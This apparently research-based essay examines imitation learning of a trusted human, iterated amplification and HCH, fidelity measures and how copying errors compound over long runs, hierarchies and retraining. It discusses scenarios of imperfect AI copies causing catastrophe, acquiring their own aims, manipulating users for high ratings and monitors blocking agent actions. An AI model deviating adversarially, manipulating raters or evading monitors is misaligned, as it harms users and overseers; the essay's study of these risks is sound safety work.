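# Imperfect Imitators at Scale: How Copying Errors Compound When Copies Do Large Amounts of Work

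## Copies of a trusted worker, and three ways of scaling them up

In some proposals for building advanced AI safely, developers train a model to act as a person whose judgement they trust would act. They then run the model at high speed, for very long stretches, and in thousands of copies that consult and train one another. Supporters hope that the copies keep the person's good sense, but the copies also differ from the person in small ways, because no training process reproduces anyone exactly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, disagree about what happens to those differences when the copies do an enormous amount of work.

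### The case of Bob

A short exchange in November 2021 covers much of the dispute. It took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish and argue. Evan Hubinger's essay there, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), argued that current machine-learning methods could produce a powerful AI with no reason ever to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone in the field, objected in the comments. Another reader, Edouard Harris, then tried to restate both positions using an invented character named Bob.

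Bob is clever, and people trust him to want good things for humanity. Suppose engineers could copy his brain into software and run it a million times faster. Suppose also that one year remains before somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The engineers could give the simulated Bob a million subjective years to devise a "pivotal act", the forum's term for an intervention large enough to remove the danger, and to tell them how to carry it out.

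Nobody can simulate Bob's brain, so on Harris's reading of Hubinger, the engineers train a model on Bob's recorded behaviour until its outputs match his, then speed up the model. The model will inherit Bob's intelligence, and it will also inherit his trustworthiness as long as the training creates no new opportunities for deception. Harris compared this to overclocking, because the engineers take a system that they trust but that is too weak to matter, and run it faster without otherwise changing it.

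Harris guessed that Yudkowsky would object to the difficulty of finding a Bob good enough to copy and scale up. Yudkowsky instead objected that engineers would not be able to make a copy faithful enough to do the work of an army of Bobs as Bob would do it until many years after the world had ended by other means. He said the copies available sooner would be imperfect and would, "if they scale to do vast amounts of work, kill you". Hubinger accepted this as a fair objection to simply imitating a person and multiplying the imitation, but he thought his own proposal avoided it.

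### Imitators and demonstrators

The engineers in Harris's story are doing imitation learning. They train a model, called the imitator, to act as Bob would. Bob is the demonstrator, the person or process being copied. The simplest technique is behaviour cloning, in which developers record what the demonstrator did in many situations and train a model to predict the recorded action from the situation, just as others train a model to predict the right label for a photograph.

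Suppose Bob reviews plans for railway stations and sends back every plan without step-free access. His imitator sends back nearly all of them but approves a few. Each of those approvals is a copying error, meaning a difference between what the imitator does and what the demonstrator, Bob, would have done. An imitator can depart from Bob and happen to be right, so a copying error isn't always a mistake. Even a perfect copy would make mistakes, because it would have Bob's blind spots. Fidelity therefore measures how closely the imitator matches Bob, regardless of how good Bob is.

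The safety case for copying a person starts from a problem with the usual alternative, which is to write down a score and train a system to maximise it. For complicated aims, nobody knows how to write the right score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society. But a system that maximises it aggressively may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. An imitator of Bob avoids this problem because it is trained to match Bob's conduct rather than to maximise a score.

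### One generation of Christiano's scheme

A perfect imitator of Bob can do what Bob can do, perhaps faster and more cheaply, but it can't answer a question that is beyond him. Iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's method for getting past this limit, alternates two operations. Amplification combines many calls to an agent into a slower system that can do more than a single call. Distillation trains one fast model to imitate the output of that slower system. One round of amplification followed by distillation is called a generation.

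Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work for the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. People's snap judgements about this may be poor, and evidence on how a transit system performs takes ten years to collect. Here, Bob is the human, whom the paper labels *H*, and *X* is the current model.

Bob splits the question into three, asking one copy of *X* which design is more useful, another which costs less in total, and a third whether either carries serious risks. Suppose the copies answer that the first design serves more people, the second is a fifth cheaper, and the first needs a tunnel that might flood. Bob decides that the extra passengers would justify the higher cost but not the risk of flooding, so he picks the second design. Bob and the three copies together form the amplified system, Amplify<sup>H</sup>(*X*).

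The trade-off between passengers and floods exists only in what Bob does with the answers he receives. The procedure contains no formula for it, which is why the scheme needs a human. Christiano and colleagues hope that *X* will pick up Bob's values as it learns to do the work.

The session produces a transcript, τ = (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*), which contains the original question, each subquestion with its answer, and Bob's conclusion; here *k* is 3. Training requires more sessions than Bob has time for, so the developers use his transcripts to train a second model, *H*′, which predicts the subquestion he would ask next and the conclusion he would draw. *H*′ then takes Bob's place and answers a large number of new questions with the help of copies of *X*. Each question yields a pair, consisting of the question and the team's final answer.

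Distillation trains *X* on only those pairs, using ordinary supervised learning. *X* learns to give in one step roughly the answer that the whole team would have reached in several. The training leaves out the subquestions, and *X*'s internal computation need not resemble Bob's procedure. In the next generation, Bob can ask a single copy of *X* a question that used to require a team.

Copying errors can come from either of the two imitators. *H*′ may misjudge how Bob would weigh a flood against a fare, and *X* may fail to reproduce what the team would have said. *H*′ also has to predict Bob's reactions to helpers who keep changing, so the developers must keep collecting transcripts and updating it. In the implementation, all of these processes run in parallel, and the target *X* has to imitate changes as *X* improves. Dividing the run into separate generations makes it easier to reason about.

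### HCH, the team that the copies stand in for

Imagine that the copying is perfect and follow the generations upward. At the start *X* gives random answers, so Bob gets no help, and *X* learns to answer as Bob would on his own. A generation later it learns to answer as Bob would with three helpers who are each as good as Bob on his own. After that, each helper has three helpers too. If every question splits into three, the model after *n* generations stands in for

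1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ⁻¹ = (3ⁿ − 1)/2

sittings of Bob. That comes to 4 sittings after two generations, 13 after three and 29,524 after ten.

Christiano calls the idealised version of this structure HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The name is recursive because a person in HCH answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who may consult further copies in the same way. HCH is a thought experiment, and nobody proposes to assemble it out of people. Christiano and colleagues say that their training process, if all goes well, ends with an agent that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the human. In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger said the reason to settle for an approximation is that the processes that might be both safe to imitate and able to compete with other AI are too inefficient to run directly.

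The scheme assumes that people can do two things, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the defence of a computer network. First, a person must be able to split the job into clear smaller parts, such as attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. Second, they must be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The splitting can be clumsy, because one copy can still learn from ten copies that together do ten per cent better than it does alone.

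The 2018 experiments tested much less than this. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human. One problem was to find where a given item ends up after *k* repetitions of a shuffle of up to 64 items. For five repetitions, the program would pose two subquestions, where the item lands after two repetitions and where an item in that new place lands after two more, and then look up the last step directly. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while direct training used tens of millions of correct examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable without an outside score, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show whether people can split up messy real questions. Even in this setting, *X* was always less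 accurate than the team it was learning from, because it was an imitation.

### Three ways of scaling

Bob's army can grow in three directions, and copying errors accumulate differently in each.

*One copy works for many steps.* This is Harris's million-year Bob. The horizon of a piece of work is its number of successive steps. Each action changes the situation the copy faces next, so an early mistake can put it in situations that Bob never encountered and the training record does not cover.

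*Many copies work in a hierarchy.* No single copy needs to work for long. The danger is that copies pass wrong answers up the hierarchy. For example, a copy that misreads the geological survey gives a wrong answer about the tunnel to a copy that has never seen the survey. Large groups of AI agents already exist, though they are not copies of Bob. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

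*Copies train on the output of copies.* An error in a single answer spoils that answer, but if the answer becomes training data, the next model can learn the error and repeat it wherever that model works. Distillation trains one model on another's output by design. Current practice is partly similar. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes a share-offering filing in which Anthropic says that it uses Claude to generate and process training data, and that each version of Claude helps to build the next.

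Christiano's scheme relies mainly on hierarchy and retraining, while other plans rely more on quantity. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers run trustworthy, roughly human-level AI systems at extremely high speed and volume to work on the remaining problems of alignment. These systems aren't copies of a particular person like Bob. The case for trusting them is that they tend to follow instructions, which the essay predicts will carry over to new situations. The plan still requires them to behave well when run at that scale.

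### Yudkowsky's argument in steps

Yudkowsky packed his objection into two sentences. Unpacked, it has three premises:

1. Copies good enough to be safe at scale come later than other AI that is dangerous in its own right.
2. The copies available earlier are imperfect.
3. Imperfection that is harmless in one copy becomes lethal over vast amounts of work.

If all three hold, a developer who relies on many copies of Bob will either wait too long for good copies or be killed by bad ones.

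Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 1 is a forecast about the order in which technologies arrive, and Harris gave the reasoning for it in his second attempt to explain what Yudkowsky meant. A developer who could reduce the risk from copying errors to the level of the remaining doubts about Bob himself would have built an AGI in the process. But copying that accurately looks much harder than the easiest route to AGI, so somebody else will have taken the easier route several years earlier. Neither man offered evidence in the thread that accurate copying is so much harder.

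The evidence since then has been mixed. Today's language models begin as imitators, trained to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the leading laboratories are increasingly focusing on this second kind of training. These models are therefore only partial evidence of what a pure imitator of one trusted person would do. They do suggest that imitation, at least of a loose kind, is part of a fast route to capable AI.

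In the same restatement, Harris makes a stronger claim: the biggest risk lies in the fidelity of the copying, not in Bob's trustworthiness, even if the errors are random rather than adversarial. Random errors serve no purpose, whereas adversarial errors occur when a copy has acquired its own aims and departs from Bob exactly where doing so helps it. Many of the worst fears about AI concern purposeful deviation, so it would matter a great deal if random errors were enough to make copying dangerous.

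Harris asked whether he had understood correctly, and Yudkowsky answered, "Closer, yeah." That is qualified agreement, so he may not have agreed with every part of Harris's restatement. He added that somebody who does "insanely complicated things with Bob" will eventually break even a faithful simulation of him, because the same treatment would break the real Bob, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before then.

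John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered the opposing intuition in the same discussion under evhub's essay, that an AI imitating people is roughly as safe as they are. He added that if those people are working on alignment, the AI's prospects are no worse than theirs and may be better, since it can have more time. Wentworth set two conditions, that the AI do the kind of research the people would actually have done and that it imitate them correctly. He thought HCH makes the first condition harder to meet, because researchers don't normally work through a vast tree of brief consultations. Copying errors make the second harder to meet. He said the argument gets riskier as either condition loosens, but he didn't say how quickly, and most of the disagreement is about that rate.

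Premise 3 is an answer to that. Yudkowsky asserted it in the thread without describing a mechanism, though he had argued the point at more length in a 2018 critique of Christiano's scheme. Volume is part of the explanation, because even a small error rate produces many faults over enough work. Raj reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents from August 2026 and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. At that rate, a person who made a thousand such decisions a week would be blocked about once a year, but across the billion there were more than 20,000 blocks. A blocked action is not a disaster, and the monitor may have stopped many harmless ones. Even a large number of small faults need not kill anyone. For premise 3 to hold, either some copying errors must be catastrophic on their own, so that enough work makes one of them likely, or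 minor errors must build on one another until the whole army is doing something Bob would never have done.

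## What it means for a copy to be close to the original

In his 2018 critique of Christiano's scheme, Yudkowsky asked how fast safety declines as copies become less exact, and how to measure the distance between a copy and the original. A copy can be almost perfect by one measure and terrible by another.

### Error rates, distances and judges

The *average error rate* is the share of test decisions on which the copy decides differently from Bob. If they both review 10,000 station plans and disagree about 100, the error rate is 1 per cent. Every disagreement counts equally, so wrongly approving a station without a fire exit raises the error rate no more than wrongly approving one with a badly placed bench.

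The error rate is also a flawed measure because Bob is not fully consistent. Suppose he approves 70 per cent of borderline plans, depending on his mood. A copy that independently approved plans at the same rate would contradict him on 42 per cent of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A cruder copy that approved them all would contradict him on only 30 per cent, so a developer who selects for a low error rate would choose the cruder copy.

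The next two measures compare probabilities. *P* denotes the probabilities of Bob's possible actions in some situation, and *Q* denotes the copy's. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one event. On the borderline plans, the copy with Bob's odds scores 0 and the cruder copy scores 0.3. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any event is at most one percentage point higher with the copy than with Bob, but the copy could still have up to a 1 per cent chance of causing a kind of disaster that Bob never would.

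Survey researchers use this measure for whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of 0.045 between simulated and real answers to questions held back from training, compared with 0.056 when the national figure is used instead of the simulation.

*KL divergence* measures how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another, and it matters which one supplies the samples:

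KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)], with samples from Bob

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*a*) ln [*Q*(*a*) / *P*(*a*)], with samples from the copy

Behaviour cloning normally minimises KL(*P*‖*Q*), since it trains the model to give high probability to what Bob did. This measure penalises a copy heavily for leaving out something Bob does, but only lightly for adding something he doesn't do. KL(*Q*‖*P*) has the opposite bias. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes how developers use KL(*Q*‖*P*) to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning.

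Finally, a developer can ask whether a *human judge* can tell the copy's work from Bob's. A copy can pass this test despite differences that the judge cannot perceive, does not understand or happens not to see. Even an ideal judge, who knew *P* and *Q* exactly and saw one decision, would guess correctly with a probability of only (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance.

### One disaster in 10,000 decisions

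Suppose the copy's only fault is that, at each decision, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching off the pumps in a tunnel full of workers, which Bob would never do. Otherwise it chooses actions with the same probabilities as Bob, so *Q*(*a*) = 0.9999 × *P*(*a*) for every other action.

The fault adds 0.01 percentage points at most to the error rate, and the total variation distance is 0.0001. In KL(*P*‖*Q*) the pumps contribute nothing, because Bob never switches them off, and all the other actions contribute the same logarithm:

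KL(*P*‖*Q*) = ln(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0001

In KL(*Q*‖*P*) the pumps contribute 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0), which is infinite.

Now take the opposite fault. Once in 10,000 decisions Bob stops all work and raises an alarm, and the copy never does.

| Measure | Copy adds a disaster | Copy omits an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KL(*P*‖*Q*), samples from Bob | 0.0001 | infinite |
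| KL(*Q*‖*P*), samples from the copy | infinite | 0.0001 |
| Ideal judge's chance of guessing right from one decision | 50.005% | 50.005% |

To calculate KL(*Q*‖*P*), the stricter of the two directions, a developer must know Bob's probability of switching off the pumps. A record of his past actions can't show whether that probability is zero or one in a billion. KL(*Q*‖*P*) is infinite if the probability is zero but only about 0.001 if it is one in a billion, even though the copy is then 100,000 times likelier than Bob to drown the workers.

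Direct testing is also slow. A judge who checks 1,000 of the copy's decisions has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the fault, and needs to check about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Copies that together make a million decisions will switch off the pumps about 100 times. Some theorems bound how often a copy does what its demonstrator would not, but they rest on strong assumptions.

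### Inputs that no test covered

Each of these figures also depends on the situations it was measured in. An average disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean a small risk everywhere, or it could mean that the copy always switches off the pumps when a certain sensor fails, which happened in 1 of every 10,000 test cases. If the copies take over an old network where that sensor fails in 1 case out of 100, the disaster rate rises a hundredfold even though the copy hasn't changed.

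Work at scale also creates situations the demonstrator never faced. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* that developers could record households of people doing tasks at a computer and train imitations of them. Many fast imitations might then be able to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Their jobs would include monitoring computers, writing code and managing other imitations.

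Wei Dai pointed out that an imitation that knows it is managing imitations will probably suspect that it is one too. Nobody in the recorded households had grounds for that suspicion, so the recordings don't show what a person who had it would do. The copy might carry on, panic or develop ambitions of its own. Cohen answered that the question is what the real people would do if called in at that moment, and he didn't think well-adjusted people would end up killing everybody. He may be right about the people, but the copy will react as they would only if it imitates them accurately in a situation that no test covered.

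### A robot that imitates by failing

Closeness can even be the wrong target. In his essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

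Christiano observes that on many natural measures the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. The person fails in 5 per cent of trials, so KL(*Q*‖*P*) for a robot that always fails is ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, KL(*Q*‖*P*) becomes infinite, because the person never does that. Total variation distance doesn't favour either behaviour, since it is 0.95 both for a robot that always fails and for one that stacks slowly in 95 per cent of trials.

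The developer wants the robot to stack slowly and successfully, even though this is a copying error. Christiano concluded that an imitator that can't match its demonstrator isn't guaranteed to do only what the demonstrator would do. He suggested falling back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. This brings back the kind of score that imitation was meant to avoid.

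Cohen was less worried, and argued in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good enough predictor will learn every human ability it is capable of learning, and that asking for more is simply wishing for a safe AGI. His reply is strongest when the demonstrator is one person. But Christiano has said that his own essay is mostly about imitating an amplified system, where a single fast model has to reproduce a team that grows with each generation.

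### Yudkowsky's imperfect copies

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a person would be as safe as that person. He was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned. He then described several inexact copies.

One copy behaves exactly like Christiano but is "5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thought that this copy would come with a pretty good guarantee, provided that the lost points were the only difference and the developers knew this for certain. The copy would keep Christiano's intentions and honesty but be slightly less competent. It would still do badly on the measures above, and far worse than the copy that drowns the tunnel workers, because a slightly duller Christiano would word almost every message differently.

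A copy can also be close in raw output, meaning that its text or code, treated as a long list of numbers, is a short straight-line distance from what the person would have produced. Two programs that differ by one character are very close on this measure, even though that character could make the pumps stop when the water rises instead of when it falls. Random changes of this size would mostly produce typing errors and broken programs. Yudkowsky was concerned about changes chosen by something clever, and he expected the safety guarantee to disappear very quickly under those changes.

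A third copy passes a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it apart from a human. He thought the guarantee was completely lost for this copy. The judge can rule out faults that a person would notice, but not subtler ones, such as a hidden side effect in a program the copy has written.

To state what Christiano's scheme would need, Yudkowsky used the letter D for the degree of imperfection that it allows. A D-imitation is a copy with that much imperfection. When developers combine D-imitations into a larger system and train new D-imitations of that system, he called the results DD-imitations. He said he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

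1. Developers can get AI powerful enough to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before other, unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds of imitation reliably preserve the goodness of the people being imitated.
3. D-imitations can together become capable enough to perform a pivotal act, with the good intentions of the members governing what the whole does. DD-imitations preserve this.
4. Developers can either trust one AI of that power to imitate faithfully, or get faithful imitations out of a group of AIs that they mostly don't trust.

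Yudkowsky doubted both halves of the fourth condition. He argued that if developers already knew how to trust such a powerful AI with imitation, they could use the same method to align an AGI directly. If they used untrusted AIs instead, they would have to weed out the unfaithful ones by checking them against real human behaviour. He wanted any such scheme to work with about 100 carefully vetted people, or else to come with a believable political plan for involving millions. He also wanted the slowdown to be closer to a factor of 20 than a factor of a million. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the project.

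The first two conditions on D conflict. A looser standard lets developers have their copies sooner but makes the copies less likely to stay good. D also has no unit, so unless someone names a measure on which small values go with preserved goodness, no one can check whether any value of D satisfies both conditions.

### Whether copying a person is harder than surpassing one

In the same critique, Yudkowsky claimed that exact imitation generally takes more ability than outperforming the original. His example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master of the board game Go. To beat Shusaku, a program only needs to find better moves than his, but to play so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference, it must also reproduce his habits and mistakes. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky inferred that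 an AI able to pass a strict Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human, because it would need all human abilities in addition to its own.

If he is right, the project would need a dangerously powerful AI to do the copying before it had a method for making that AI safe.

Christiano replied that he totally agreed, and that this was why his scheme couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He was counting instead on a smarter overseer with insight into how the model reaches its answers, and on techniques for preventing a model's worst behaviour. He said that if someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

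That settles premise 1 of Yudkowsky's argument for exact copies, at least between these two. But the premise is about copies good enough to be safe at scale, which might be much easier to make. Dai and Cohen argued about those in *Just Imitate Humans?*. Dai thought safe-enough imitations were still a much smaller target than human-level AGI. An AGI can model people coarsely wherever its task allows, but whoever builds an imitator doesn't know which details of a mind affect safety, so the imitator has to spend effort copying quirks and stray memories too. He added that AI trained by reinforcement learning tends to match human players at multiplayer video games before anybody can build good imitations of those players.

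Cohen accepted that AI will reach human-level performance on some tasks before it can imitate humans well, but he denied that taking over the world was one of them. An AI that tried it would need to predict how people would reason about its moves, including those in many plans it never carried out. An imitator only has to predict a few people in situations they actually meet. He therefore expected that an AI able to predict people well would need little further training to become dangerous, so a careful team with a modest lead could have its imitators working first. He and Dai disagreed about whether an AI can overpower people without understanding them well. Dai suspected that it could, but neither had data.

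### Measured copies of real people

Some data now exists on how well language models imitate particular people. Social scientists call these imitators digital twins, and usually make one by giving an existing model a long record of a person's answers or an interview transcript, then asking it to respond as that person would.

In a well-known early study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults after a two-hour interview with each. The original headline figure was 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this meant that the simulations matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later, not that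 85 per cent of answers matched. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 70 per cent on the same scale.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added people's survey answers to the interviews. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and tested the twins on questions held back from the record. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants to 19 new studies.

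| Study | Test | Twin's accuracy | Baseline without personal information | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, rerun | 150 survey questions | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 88 held-back questions | 71.7% | 59.2% (random guessing) | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 164 outcomes in new studies | 74.8% | 73.4% (same model, told nothing about the person) | none given |

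The last two rows give partial credit for near misses, so their percentages are not comparable with the first. The baselines show that accuracy alone can make a copy look closer to the original than it is. In the rerun, always giving the most common answer is 75 per cent as accurate as the participants' own retest, and the twins close about two thirds of the remaining gap. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, a person's full record added only 1.4 percentage points, and twins built from demographic details alone were just as accurate, at 74.6 per cent. The average correlation between twins and their originals was about 0.20, and the twins' answers were closer to those of the uninformed model than to those of the people they represented.

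In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed four public datasets, including those two, and found that predicting the average human answer for everyone would have beaten the language models in all four. They then examined how each person's answer to a particular question differed from the average, keeping only the part of the difference that stayed the same when the person answered again. The models recovered about a tenth of this stable part, whereas the person's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to how people in general score.

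The rerun by Park and colleagues had more encouraging results. Twins given both interviews and survey answers agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation only 64 per cent. The newer model may partly explain this, but the questions probably matter too. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins captured far more of what was individual in people's support for policies than in their other answers. Twins seem to do well when the record bears on the question and to answer like the average person when it doesn't. A developer would have to expect Bob's copy to respond like the average person, too, when it met problems unlike those in his record.

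Further training did not reliably fix this. Both fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered less of the individual pattern than they had before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues raised an open model's accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, but they trained it on other participants' answers to the test questions.

Many of the twins' errors resemble a person's failure to imitate a calculator. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins answered correctly. They also offered a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death against a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of the people refused it, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. Richer records didn't help in Park and colleagues' games for real money, where the better-informed twins predicted people's choices no more accurately than the demographic twins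 or a forecast of the average choice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work using the Psych-201 benchmark, which found that models become less like people when developers train them further after their initial imitation of human text.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that ability arrives before exact imitation. They are weaker evidence about copies that are merely good enough to be safe, because a safe copy of Bob needn't repeat his mistakes about African countries. The studies also measure answers to questionnaires and short tasks, whereas a developer copying Bob could record years of his work instead of a few hours of his opinions. Still, the twins' errors don't resemble those of the Christiano who is five IQ points duller. The twins often know more than their originals and are less distinctive, so a copy of Bob with the same faults might be cleverer than he is but lack the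 particular judgement the engineers chose him for.

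## Errors over a long run of steps

Harris's million-year Bob does one enormous piece of work, in which each decision depends on the ones before it. Suppose a copy of Bob takes over the design of a new station. The job needs *T* decisions in a row, and at each one the copy has a probability *e* of departing from what Bob would have done. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without any is

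(1 − *e*)<sup>*T*</sup>

When the error rate *e* is 1 in 10,000, the copy makes 1,000 decisions without an error about 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 decisions about 37 per cent of the time. It has a chance *s* of making ln(*s*)/ln(1 − *e*) decisions without an error, which is 6,931 decisions for a 50 per cent chance and 2,231 for an 80 per cent chance. Halving the error rate doubles both numbers of decisions.

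A clean run is a strict standard, though, because the copy might put one bench in the wrong place and then carry on exactly as Bob would. The harm to a long job depends mostly on what the copy does after it first departs from what Bob would do.

### Losing the way after one mistake

Early in the job, the copy puts the ticket hall below the flood level, which Bob never does. It then has to decide where to put the hall's pumps. Bob's record contains no pump decisions for a hall that low, so the copy's training gives it little guidance. The developers also can't rely on the error rate *e* here, because they measured it in situations that Bob gets into.

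Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Count a step as lost if the copy does worse on it than Bob would have done, and let each step cost at most one unit. Until its first mistake, the copy faces the same situations as Bob, so *e* applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. In the worst case the copy never finds its way back, and loses that step and all the later ones, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives the average loss:

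Σ (*T* − *t* + 1) × *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*t*−1</sup> ≤ *eT*(*T* + 1)/2, summing from *t* = 1 to *T*

For long jobs the bound is about *eT*²/2, so doubling the length of the job quadruples it. The loss can never exceed *T*, because there are only *T* steps to lose. If each mistake loses only the step where it happens, the average loss is *eT*.

Here are both cases for an error rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Steps in the job | Chance of a clean run | Average steps lost if mistakes are irrecoverable | Average steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
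|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 48 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 3,679 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | about 90,000 | 10 |

At 1,000 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 50 lost steps, and the exact sum is 48. That is nearly 500 times what a copy with the same error rate loses when each mistake affects only one step.

The timing of errors also matters. Suppose the copy makes a mistake at its first decision 10 per cent of the time and never makes one later. Its average error rate over 1,000 steps is still 1 in 10,000, but now it loses an average of 100 steps. The general bound is *eT*² rather than half of that because it has to cover such cases.

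Like the average error rate, this way of counting errors treats a drowned tunnel crew and a misplaced bench as equally bad. The theory therefore describes how much of Bob's usefulness a copy loses over a long job, but not whether a copy that has gone off course is doing harmless nonsense or something dreadful.

### Asking Bob about the copy's mistakes

One remedy is to show the copy what Bob would do in the situations its own mistakes create. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this into a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developers let the current copy do the job and record every situation it reaches. They then ask Bob what he would have done in each, add his answers to the training data, and retrain the copy. The new copy makes different mistakes and reaches different situations, so they repeat the process.

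After a few rounds, the data contains Bob's advice on ticket halls below the flood level. He might say to stop drawing pumps and move the hall.

How much this helps depends on whether the job allows mistakes to be corrected. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the standard measure, recoverability. The recoverability parameter *μ* is the most that a single wrong decision, in any situation, can set the job back if Bob takes over straight afterwards and does the rest. If the worst mistake takes Bob 20 steps' worth of work to repair, *μ* is 20. A copy that makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in its own run, as in the 1,000-step example, then loses at most 2 steps on average. If some mistake ruins the whole job even when Bob takes over, *μ* is as large as *T* and the quadratic bound returns.

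This definition describes Bob's ability to recover, not the copy's. Behaviour cloning on Bob's ordinary work can produce a copy that can't recover from its first mistake, even in a job where Bob would fix the problem in a minute. DAgger teaches the copy to recover by training it on Bob's repairs.

It also takes up much of Bob's time. He has to comment on long stretches of work that he didn't do, and he could comment on only a tiny fraction of the million-year Bob's work. Some schemes go further and have the copy query its demonstrator the whole time it is running.

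Even unlimited patience on Bob's part may not be enough. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked what the best conceivable learner could achieve. They considered jobs with |*S*| possible situations and a learner that has *N* practice runs, each *T* steps long, during which it can ask the demonstrator what he would do. For every such learner there is some job on which its average loss is at least a constant times

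|*S*|*T*²/*N*

Keeping this loss the same while doubling the length of the job takes four times as many runs. This holds even if Bob always does the same thing in the same situation, because some situations will not come up in any of the *N* runs. If one comes up later, the learner has no information about what Bob would do there or what its own actions would lead to, so it can only guess. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed jobs in which a bad guess leads to a large loss.

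They also proved that plain behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is consistent, so DAgger has no advantage over it in the worst case. The worst case allows mistakes that nobody can repair, so this result doesn't contradict the case for DAgger, which relies on mistakes being recoverable.

It helps to have an exact model of how the world responds to the learner's actions. Rajaraman and colleagues showed how to use one to reduce the loss to the order of |*S*|*T*<sup>3/2</sup>/*N*. For a 1,000-step job, this is an improvement by a factor of about 32, ignoring constants. A team has such a model when it copies a chess player, because the rules of chess are known, but not when it copies somebody who builds railways.

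In their original example, Ross and Bagnell constructed a job in which a copy with error rate *e* loses about *eT*² steps. Rajaraman and colleagues also noticed that behaviour cloning would learn this job perfectly from a single recording, so it would never have the error rate that the example assumes. Ross and Bagnell showed what follows from a given error rate, but did not establish what error rate a sensible training method would produce.

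### Learning from whole runs

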